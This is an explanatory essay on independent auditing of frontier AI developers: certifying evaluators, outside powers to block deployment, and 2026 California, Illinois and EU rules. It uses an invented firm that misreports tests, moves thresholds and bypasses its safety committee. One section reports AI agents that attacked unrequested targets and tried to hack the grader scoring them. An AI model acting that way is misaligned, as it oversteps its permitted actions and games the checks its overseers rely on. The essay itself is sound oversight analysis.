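# Independent verification of AI safety compliance: certified evaluators and an outside power to refuse deployment

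## How AI safety compliance is checked today, and what the two proposals would change

Developers of advanced AI models publish their own safety rules for severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. In most cases the developer writes the rules, announces that it has followed them and decides when to release the model. Independent verification would give part of this work to evaluators, who are people or organisations outside the developer that examine its models, records or conduct and report a judgement. Two proposals would give evaluators more weight. One is to certify them, so that a formal finding that they are competent would support their reports. The other is to give a body outside the developer the legal power to refuse deployment of a model.

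Both proposals concern frontier models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define these as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. They chose capability over computing power or money spent because it relates more directly to risk. A model can drop out of the category without changing, because the state of the art advances.

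A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what safeguards it then applies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, an internal team usually starts with a capability assessment, which tests whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to substantially assist with developing chemical or biological weapons. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and runs a mitigation assessment to judge how well they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer decides what is acceptable by weighing how people will use the model and the wider risk landscape.

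Outsiders can take part at either stage if the developer engages them. The Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work but does not replace it, for the fair reason that internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders can. But those teams also work for a company with a launch date, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off prematurely.

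### From rule to consequence

In this invented example, a developer called Larkmoor has a rule in its framework that if a model solves more than 20% of a set of biology tasks, Larkmoor will not release it until its safeguards have withstood 100 hours of attack by skilled testers.

| Link | At Larkmoor | Who usually controls it today |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The 20% limit and the 100 hours | The developer writes it and can amend it |
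| Claim | "Our new model solves 14%" | The developer |
| Evidence | Test logs, the model itself, minutes of meetings | The developer produces it, holds it and decides who sees it |
| Judgement | The model is under the limit | The developer's staff, sometimes with outsiders it has invited |
| Consequence | Release, delay or more safeguards | The developer |

The law covers a few parts of this chain. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to the summary in Libnanews' *AI*. The provider itself still has to produce the information about risk. US law requires less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a legislative proposal of December 2026, observes that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release.

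Outsiders have the most trouble getting access to evidence. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors let the company approve each member of the research teams in many cases.

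"Checking" can also mean two different activities, which Brundage and colleagues call verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as Larkmoor's 14%, so an evaluator who only verifies will never find a danger that Larkmoor did not mention. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or an organisation, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI audit" for work that combines the two and relies on deep access to non-public information.

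### Who does the reviewing

Internal review is the developer examining itself. It has the best access and the worst conflict of interest.

A developer can also hire a contractor. The Frontier Model Forum calls one version of this "supplementation", in which outsiders add expertise or staff for a period of intensive testing. The Forum says this work is less about judging safety claims than about designing a specialised assessment or adding capacity. Even if the contractor is excellent and honest, the developer still picks the firm and sets the task.

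Independent review requires more than an evaluator who works outside the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers and practitioners, lists minimum conditions: no frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluating organisation or has other significant business with it, no payment depends on the findings, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control. The letter does not rule out payment by the developer, so an evaluator can meet every condition and still want next year's contract, which makes independent review harder to distinguish from contractor review. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan relayed what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In the same article,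 Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) holds that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. This is close to right about who usually chooses the reviewer, but "entirely" is a little strong, since government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release.

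### Four words for a qualification

Independence concerns an evaluator's interests and is separate from competence. People often confuse four terms for an official qualification.

Registration puts a name on a list. A car's registration, for example, records who keeps the car but not whether its brakes work. Certification is a formal finding that a named person is competent to do a defined job, as when a lifeguard passes a rescue test. Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify others, and a hospital looks for it when sending blood samples to an outside laboratory. A licence is a government permission without which an activity is unlawful, and the government can withdraw it, so even a skilled driver may not drive after losing her licence.

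The choice of word matters because a bad evaluator can keep working after dropping off a voluntary register but must stop after losing a licence. California passed a law for a register of AI auditors in September 2026, and in November an expert panel recommended adding licences that the state could revoke, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. All four words, as used here, apply to the evaluator, so an examination by a certified evaluator does not make a model certified.

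The job being certified is harder to define in AI than at a swimming pool. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for experts in subjects as different as cybersecurity, privacy and mental health, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Few people could be certified in all of them.

### Three ways for Larkmoor to fail

In March Larkmoor announces that its new model solved 14% of the biology tasks, and releases it. Nobody outside the company has seen the test logs. This is self-declared compliance: a developer says it has met a rule, and nobody outside has checked the evidence. Such statements can be true, but Larkmoor's is misleading because its staff ran the tasks without the search and analysis tools that paying customers get. With those tools, the model solves 31%. An evaluator with access to the model and the tasks can discover this by rerunning the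 test with the tools on.

By June there is a successor, which solves 35% of the tasks with the tools on, and Larkmoor reports the figure honestly. Two weeks before the launch, it publishes a new version of its framework that raises the limit to 40%, so the release now complies. Altered rules are safety rules that a developer has changed so that they permit conduct the earlier version prohibited. An evaluator who repeats the test gets 35%, compares it with 40% and correctly reports that Larkmoor's claim is true. To see the problem, she needs the old version, the date of the change and the reasons Larkmoor recorded at the time. She also has to judge those reasons, because a revision can be sound, for example if biologists have shown that the tasks are much easier than real laboratory work.

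The autumn model solves only 12%. Larkmoor's framework also requires a safety committee to approve every release, and the committee approves this one on a Monday. But the sales department gave customers the launch date the previous Thursday, and engineers started the rollout over the weekend, without waiting for the committee's decision. This is governance on paper, meaning that committees, policies and sign-offs exist in documents but do not affect decisions. The autumn model may be harmless, but even a flawless test of it would not show whether the committee can stop a release. That becomes a problem when the committee has a reason to refuse a later model and the company releases it anyway.

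A test of the model alone can catch the March failure but will miss the other two. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the whole by one part. They argue that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices together, and an evaluator who examines only the model leaves out most of the organisation. Reading Larkmoor's documents would help with the altered limit, but much less with the committee, because its charter and minutes are in order. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documentation represents intended designs and gives a limited view of how things work in practice. An evaluator would also have to compare the minutes with the launch orders and talk to the engineers.

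Even the March failure would be harder to catch in a real laboratory than in a story. Evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain notoriously hard to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). If two competent teams test the same model and get 14% and 31%, somebody has to decide which set-up was fair.

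### What each proposal lacks without the other

Suppose first that California or another government certifies evaluators but does nothing else. A certified evaluator finds the 31% in March and tells Larkmoor before the launch. Larkmoor disputes her set-up and releases on schedule. Her contract may allow her to publish the finding, and some customers may care.

Brundage and colleagues point to testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which identified safety problems that developers then addressed before release. This is the best evidence that outside evaluation can work without the power to compel developers to act. But these developers were willing to act on the findings, so their cases give little guidance on what a developer would do if a finding meant giving up a major launch.

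Suppose a government creates a refusal authority, a body outside the developer with the legal power to block a model's deployment or stop its use, but gives it no evaluators. Larkmoor submits a file with the figure of 14%. If the authority accepts the figure, it is officially approving Larkmoor's own declaration of compliance. If it refuses out of suspicion, it will have no evidence to show a court when Larkmoor appeals. The authority could hire its own evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. Either way, someone competent has to examine the model before the authority can sensibly refuse it.

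Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combined the two proposals in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research, and for a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk. He based the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that inspects aircraft designs before they fly. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, has asked for an international authority similar to a drug regulator, to which companies would have to submit evidence before marketing a model. Amodei runs a company that such an agency would regulate, which is a reason to read his details closely but not an argument against the design.

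The design would still let Larkmoor's June model through if the law tells the certified evaluator and the refusal authority to apply the developer's own current rules, because both would then use the 40% limit. Brundage and colleagues say auditing is useful only if there is a meaningful set of standards to audit against. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the California panel drew the same conclusion and recommended that the state set baseline standards.

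Some doubt that making assessments mandatory improves them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to get deeper changes made. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will volunteer for tests just to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements prevent this. Both worries can be valid, because a weak legal test and a voluntary test done for show can each produce a certificate that gives no real assurance of safety. Much therefore depends on what the law requires evaluators to examine.

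### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Calls for testing and monitoring AI go back most of a decade, but the situation changed in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked business and government websites in a series of incidents while their developers were testing how well they could hack. In the best-known incident, in July, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that was scoring their performance. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears a more capable swarm with the same disposition, which he thinks could come within six to twelve months, though the incident itself cannot confirm that forecast.

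He also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In the September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could verify whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. By mid-November both companies had brought evaluators in, though many researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Amodei cites bank supervision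 as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but lack a bank supervisor's authority. A bank supervisor answers to a regulator, whereas these evaluators are present because the developer agreed to have them, and they cannot stop a release.

Refusing deployment would not have prevented the damage in the July incident if the outside body could act only when a model went on sale, because the agents did their damage during a test. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on November 30, includes earlier checks. It would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

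## Certifying evaluators: competence, examinations and registers

The laws and proposals of 2026 call for evaluators who are "qualified" or have "demonstrated competence", but few specify what an evaluator must be able to do. Certification requires more detail, because an examiner can only test for skills that somebody has listed. The case of Larkmoor, the invented developer that misreported a test, moved a limit and bypassed its own committee within one year, suggests a rough list of these skills.

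### Four competences, seldom in one person

To catch Larkmoor's misleading 14%, an evaluator needs skill in dangerous-capability testing, which measures how far a model can help someone do serious harm. She has to be able to rebuild the test and know enough biology to tell a laboratory protocol that would work from one that merely reads well. In practice, one person often handles the engineering and another the biology.

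Larkmoor's rule also requires 100 hours of attacks on the safeguards by skilled testers, so someone has to judge whether the testers were skilled enough. That takes security expertise, as does checking whether a thief could copy the model or whether an agent could escape a test and get into other companies' computers. The evaluator needs the same expertise to protect her own office, since a firm that holds unreleased models and confidential results is an attractive target for intruders.

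Audit method, as accountants practise it, means working out what evidence would settle a claim, sampling it, tracing each record to its origin and documenting the work so that a colleague could repeat it. An evaluator trained in this would have asked in June for every earlier version of the 20% limit. The autumn release called for organisational inquiry, which is closer to accident investigation and includes interviewing engineers without their managers present.

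Few people have had the years it takes to learn all of this. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, wrote in The Korea Times in July 2026 that large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against written controls but have not yet added knowledge of frontier models to that method. Specialised evaluation laboratories, they wrote, have the technical depth, but they test models and do not usually attest to a company's compliance.

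People on opposite sides of the argument about regulation describe the same shortage of qualified AI evaluators. The Certification Working Group, a panel of academics, auditors and company staff, found in *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) that too few experts understood both AI and certification, and it expected demand to exceed their capacity. A coalition of business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, later called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). These are judgements rather than counts of evaluators, and they come from interested parties. The business groups were opposing an auditing bill, and the Malackowskis sell assurance.

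In practice, an evaluation needs a team, so certifying people and accrediting organisations are separate jobs. Certifying that one person is good at capability testing does not establish that her employer will also send a security specialist, that a manager won't interfere with her findings or that the firm will keep the logs secure. These depend on the organisation, so an accreditor has to examine its staffing, supervision, records and security.

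An accreditor should also check whether team members tend to miss different defects. If two testers each find 60% of the defects in a case and their misses are unrelated, each defect has a 40% × 40% = 16% chance of being missed by both, so together they find 84%. If they learned the same methods in the same laboratory and miss the same defects, the second tester adds almost nothing.

### What existing standards and credentials test

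ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people in any trade, such as welding. It requires the certifier to base its scheme on an analysis of the job, keep its interest in selling training from influencing who passes, recertify holders at intervals and have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing certificates. Whoever designs the scheme decides what an AI evaluator should know, so a certifier could follow the standard and still run a poor examination if its analysis of the job was wrong.

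The Certification Working Group explains that a certification body usually needs its own accreditation from a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, before others treat its certificates as legitimate.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit AI management systems against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures through which a company governs its AI. The requirements cover the competence of the audit team and the time an audit should take. An auditor working under ISO/IEC 42006 would examine whether Larkmoor has a process for assessing risk, but she would not have to run the biology tasks herself. In 2024, the Working Group complained that AI management standards focus on how a company makes decisions and do not specify whether the goal is safety, efficiency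 or profit.

The best-known audit credential for individuals is Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification and sit a multiple-choice examination on AI governance and risk, AI operations and audit techniques. It is a sensible test of whether an experienced auditor understands AI well enough to audit a bank's use of it. It does not require candidates to get a dangerous answer out of a model, find an error in a test harness (the software that runs the tasks and scores them) or work out from calendars who actually approved a launch.

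Computer security has more demanding examinations. The Offensive Security Certified Professional examination gives candidates about a day to break into a set of machines and another to write up how they did it. Dangerous-capability testing has no widely recognised equivalent. This may be the most important gap, because a candidate can learn the vocabulary of testing without being able to carry out a test.

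### California's two tiers

California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may claim official status as an AI auditor. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks.

The register applies only to "covered AI audits", which the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Another California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so an audit of whether Larkmoor had followed its own framework would count. A laboratory's test of what the model can do in biology would probably fall outside the definition if it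 did not also assess legal compliance.

To register, an auditor gives the state's Government Operations Agency its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Registration does not require an examination, and the agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

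Even so, the register works partly like a licence. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. California has no means of stopping an incompetent auditor from registering, but it will be able to remove one later.

The rules after registration are stricter. An auditor may not take on a case if a financial, business, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable payment for the audit does not count. It may not audit its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the matter under audit. The team must "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills the audit needs, so the law does not require any one member to have them all.

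Legislators relaxed the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. The April 2025 version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), barred an auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids seeking or accepting one only while the individual is taking part in the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating with the company as soon as that work ends.

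Each audit ends in a signed report to the company. The report must set out the scope, the results and their basis, remedies for each deficiency where appropriate, and whether the company followed the internal safety standards within that scope. It must also list what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in access, which makes it harder for a developer to present one small test as a full examination to customers. The auditor keeps the supporting documents for at least ten years.

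A licensed accountant or accounting firm counts as meeting AB 1405's reporting and independence requirements if it complies with its profession's own rules and its report covers the required subjects. The requirements this replaces include the duty to send a competent team. The accounting profession has its own competence rule, but it was not written with frontier models in mind, and complaints go to the Board of Accountancy, whose experience is in accounting.

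SB 813 requires more of an applicant. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a prospective IVO must submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency verify the application. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from that company, but payment may not depend on the result.

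That is closer to accreditation, since the state examines an organisation's competence in advance. The agency still has to write the criteria that will determine how rigorous the examination is. The law requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they work for the companies that would be examined.

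Each designated IVO must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its standards and methods, changes in its governance policies or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to the information in its application. The report does not have to include the IVO's findings about any developer.

Companies don't have to hire an IVO, and those that do gain only a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that an early draft would have created a presumption in such lawsuits that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified the model. Dropping the presumption weakened the incentive to seek verification but also removed a reason to shop for the most lenient certifier.

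Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom moved some of their deadlines forward with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes application requirements and criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Agency opens the auditor register and starts issuing numbers | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
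| Unregistered covered audits become unlawful | January 1, 2029 | No change |

Summaries of these dates need checking, because Mondaq's (2026) guide for companies gives the register's deadline as May 1, 2027 in one place and December 1, 2027 in another. The order sets December 1. It doesn't cover the ban on unregistered audits, so registration will be optional for about 13 months. The order also commissioned the recommendations that the state's expert panel delivered in November, including the proposal for revocable licences.

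### Illinois, Washington and Brussels

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed in July 2026, by contrast requires developers to hire an auditor but creates no procedure for deciding who counts as one. The act applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The yearly audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

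The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, so an auditor who understands only models or only management will miss part of the framework.

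The Malackowskis point out that Illinois has no licence, certificate, register or disciplinary board to back this standard. They go too far in adding that the statute forbids the research relationships many evaluation laboratories have with developers. By their own account, the law bars an auditor who shares a financial interest with the developer, and a joint research project need not create such an interest.

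The developer hires its auditor, so it will be the first to judge whether the auditor is competent. The auditor's report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods used, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the state attorney general may see it. A poor choice of auditor could be discovered this way, but only after the audit. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

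The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026, would combine the two states' approaches. A federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. Had the bill become law, a federal body would have vouched for the auditors Illinois wants.

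The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign it commit, with some exceptions, to having independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. Under the Code, evaluators are adequately qualified if they have significant expertise in the relevant risk and experience of evaluating models for it, have suitable information security, and have agreed to protect confidential commercial information. This standard suits the work better than Illinois's wording because it ties expertise to a specific risk, so someone who is good at testing models for hacking ability would not qualify to test them for biological weapons risk.

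The Code has no register or examination either, and the developer applies the criteria. The Code excuses a developer that looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, provided the developer accounts for the extra uncertainty. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a developer that sets high standards for them or searches half-heartedly can end up with none.

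### An examination with planted defects

None of these schemes requires applicants to find a defect before admitting them. The following hypothetical examination shows what such a test could measure and where it would go wrong.

Examiners create a fictitious developer and plant 20 defects in it. The candidate gets access to a model, the test logs, two versions of the safety framework, a year of minutes, the launch orders and three actors who play employees. One defect is a biology test run without tools. Another is a scoring program that counts a correct answer in Spanish as a failure. A third is a contractor's old password that still opens the store where the developer keeps the model, and a fourth is a release that a committee approved a day after it began. The candidate has several days and must find at least 16 defects to pass.

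Suppose that a candidate has the same chance, p, of finding each defect, and that finding one does not help with another. The chance of finding exactly k defects is then the number of ways to choose k out of 20, multiplied by p to the power k and by (1 − p) to the power (20 − k). For a weak candidate with p = 0.6, the chance of finding exactly 16 is 3.5%, exactly 17 is 1.2%, exactly 18 is 0.3%, and 19 or 20 together about 0.05%. The total is 5.1%. The same sum for other candidates, and for an examination twice as long, gives these results:

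| Share of defects a candidate finds on average | Chance of finding at least 16 of 20 | Chance of finding at least 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 41% | 30% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% |

The examination distinguishes weak candidates from strong ones well, but it is little use for judging those in between. Doubling its length improves the results for both weak and strong candidates but also doubles the expense.

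How far an employer or a regulator can trust the certificate also depends on who takes the examination. If 20 of 100 candidates find 90% of defects and the other 80 find 60%, about 19 strong candidates and 4 weak ones pass, so roughly one certificate in six goes to a weak evaluator. If only 5 of the 100 are strong, about 5 strong and 5 weak candidates pass, so about half the certificates go to weak evaluators. The shortage of evaluators thus makes the same examination less reliable. With 40 defects and a pass mark of 32, about one certificate in ten would go to a weak evaluator when only 5 of the 100 candidates are strong.

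Retakes similarly weaken the examination. A candidate who finds 60% of defects and has three attempts, each with fresh defects, has about a 15% chance of passing at least once. That chance will be much higher if the examiners reuse old defects, because candidates tell each other about them.

A real candidate's p varies by area. Suppose the 20 defects include five each in capability testing, security, audit method and organisational inquiry. A technical specialist who finds all 15 in the first three areas and one in organisational inquiry scores 16 and passes, although she missed four of the five signs that the committee was a formality. The examiners could require at least three out of five in every area, but that would fail many excellent specialists who would be working in teams anyway. It would be better to certify people by area and have the accreditor check that a firm's team covers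 all four.

Examiners also have to mark down false alarms. A candidate who calls every document suspicious will find all 20 defects, but in a real audit each false alarm can delay a sound product. So the case needs plenty of material that looks odd but is in order, such as a limit that the developer raised for valid, documented scientific reasons, and candidates who raise too many false alarms should fail.

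Planted defects are useful in examinations because the examiners know the right answers, which nobody does with a new frontier model. But examiners can only plant defects they have thought of, so a high score is good evidence that an evaluator will find known kinds of failure and weaker evidence that they will find dangers nobody has seen before.

### Renewal, discipline and withdrawal

Certificates in this field should expire quickly because the systems being tested change. An evaluator who passed in 2024 had shown that she could test chatbots, but agents that work for hours and attack other companies' websites call for different tests. An early version of SB 813 would have designated organisations for renewable three-year periods. The final law sets no term and relies on the annual report and the agency's power to suspend or terminate a designation. Registered auditors under AB 1405 pay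 an annual fee but are not re-examined.

An organisation can lose its competence as soon as a key person leaves. A registered auditor in California has 90 days to correct published information that has become materially wrong. An IVO reports changes to its application in its annual report, so one that loses its only biologist just after reporting could keep its designation for most of a year before the agency finds out, unless the agency's new procedures prevent this. A shorter notice period for changes in key staff would add little burden.

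Having individual evaluators look for a few newly planted defects each year would test their current skill better than the lectures that many professions accept for renewing certification. A certifier could add a back-check, in which a second evaluator independently examines a real case that the first has already judged.

Disciplinary rules have to distinguish error from misconduct. An evaluator who finds 90% of defects will find all of a set of 20 defects only about 12% of the time, so withdrawing certificates after any missed defect would soon disqualify nearly everyone. Repeated misses justify retraining or a narrower certificate, while inventing a test result or hiding a business tie to the developer justifies removal from the register, even if the evaluator's conclusion was right.

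The grounds that the agency must consider under SB 813 fit this distinction fairly well. They include material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, failure to follow appropriate standards, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

AB 1405 lets any individual report misconduct by a registered auditor and protects the auditor's employees who do so. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix or contest the problem. Notice and a chance to respond matter more for AI evaluators than in most trades, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings has a motive to complain.

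Removing an auditor from the register still leaves gaps. AB 1405 registers the person or business that sells the audit and does not list employees separately, so someone whose bad work got one firm removed could join another. Certifying individuals would close that gap if certifiers shared their decisions. A removed firm's old reports also remain in circulation, though the ten-year rule on documents makes it possible to go back and check which ones are still reliable.

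### Objections to certifying now

Industry groups argue that the field is too young for compulsory audits. The Business Software Alliance told the California Senate in 2025 that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. They are right about much of this. Competent teams can still disagree about how to measure a dangerous capability, and a certificate could make an unreliable method look official or tie evaluators to a test that no longer suits newer models.

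The coalition that opposed AB 1405 called the field virtually non-existent, but in the same letter it asked for auditors with "appropriate certification confirming their credentials" and for legal consequences when they misbehave. The bill would begin to supply some of this. If the coalition's objection is taken as an argument against ever starting, it is circular, because few people will train as auditors until there is work for them, and legislators will hesitate to require audits until there are auditors to do them. The Certification Working Group describes the same problem from the investor's side, where nobody builds a certification scheme without some sign that customers will want it.

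The Malackowskis answer with the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when electricity was burning down buildings and few people understood it. In their telling, someone first devises a way to measure a new technology, and a profession then forms around the measurement. Because measurement comes first, the comparison supports starting tests early but less clearly supports issuing certificates early. An electrical fault that starts a fire will also usually start one again under the same conditions, whereas Larkmoor's figures of 14% and 31% differed even though they came from the same model and tasks.

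The objection also applies unevenly to the four competences. Audit method and security testing are established trades, and checking whether an evaluator can trace a record, break a password or disclose a conflict of interest does not require a settled science of AI risk. Only dangerous-capability testing is immature. For this testing, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggested in 2024 that evaluators who cannot yet rely on agreed standards should show their work so that others can evaluate it. AB 1405 similarly requires recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist. A certifier could begin with the established skills, use planted defects to examine capability testing, and state on the certificate which risks it covers.

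Another worry is that certification protects the firms that already have it. They can afford the paperwork, sit on the committees that write the criteria and turn away cheaper or more awkward competitors. This is a particular concern in AI evaluation because some of the best testers work in small research groups that have never done a formal audit. ISACA's requirement of an earlier audit qualification would exclude most of them. Illinois's reference to generally accepted auditing standards and California's separate route for accountants may also favour accounting firms.

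A register does less harm of this kind than a licence. California must keep its fees within the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The civil-liberties group Oakland Privacy supported the early bill partly because a public list would help companies with no experience of audits find an auditor. The list would at least make unknown auditors visible to these companies.

An examination can also be fairer to newcomers than requiring years of experience, as long as anyone may take it and examiners don't know who employs the candidates they mark. A 26-year-old who finds 18 of 20 defects has better evidence of her ability than a partner with a long client list who has never taken the test. Certifiers could let people who narrowly fail work under supervision, which would also produce more evaluators. Small organisations would still struggle to pay for secure computers and for staff between contracts.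 Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that governments fund new evaluators and explore pooled funding alongside a licensing system.

Even then, some good evaluators will remain uncertified because they lack the time or do not want an official title. A law can reserve formal compliance audits for certified teams and leave everyone else free to test models and publish what they find. California's definition of a covered audit seems to allow this already. Any move to licences should preserve that freedom, because if a certifier overlooks a kind of danger, the evaluators it trains and examines will probably overlook it too.

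## Appointing, paying and supervising evaluators

An examination can show that an evaluator is able to find a defect, but not that she will report it. A competent evaluator with a reason to be lenient may give a false clearance, passing a model or a claim that should have failed. For example, a certified evaluator whose firm earns half its income from Larkmoor could run the March test with and without the tools. She could then accept the company's argument that the tools make the test unfair and report the lower figure of 14%. Her firm would keep the contract, and she would not have reported any incorrect numbers.

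Some of the pressure on evaluators does not come from fees. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses the judgement calls behind its pilot assessment. METR offered companies a silent exit, challenged redactions only when it had strong grounds, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. METR stands by its conclusions, and each choice is defensible, but an evaluator that did not need the companies' cooperation might still have made some of them differently.

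### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | What a developer can do after an unwelcome finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | The developer | The developer | Hire someone else next time |
| Licensed list | The developer, from evaluators a government has licensed | The developer | Move to a more lenient licensee |
| Assignment | A public body | A common fund | Contest the finding, but not pick the next evaluator |
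| Public agency | The government, using its own staff | Taxpayers | Contest the finding, or lobby the agency's political superiors |

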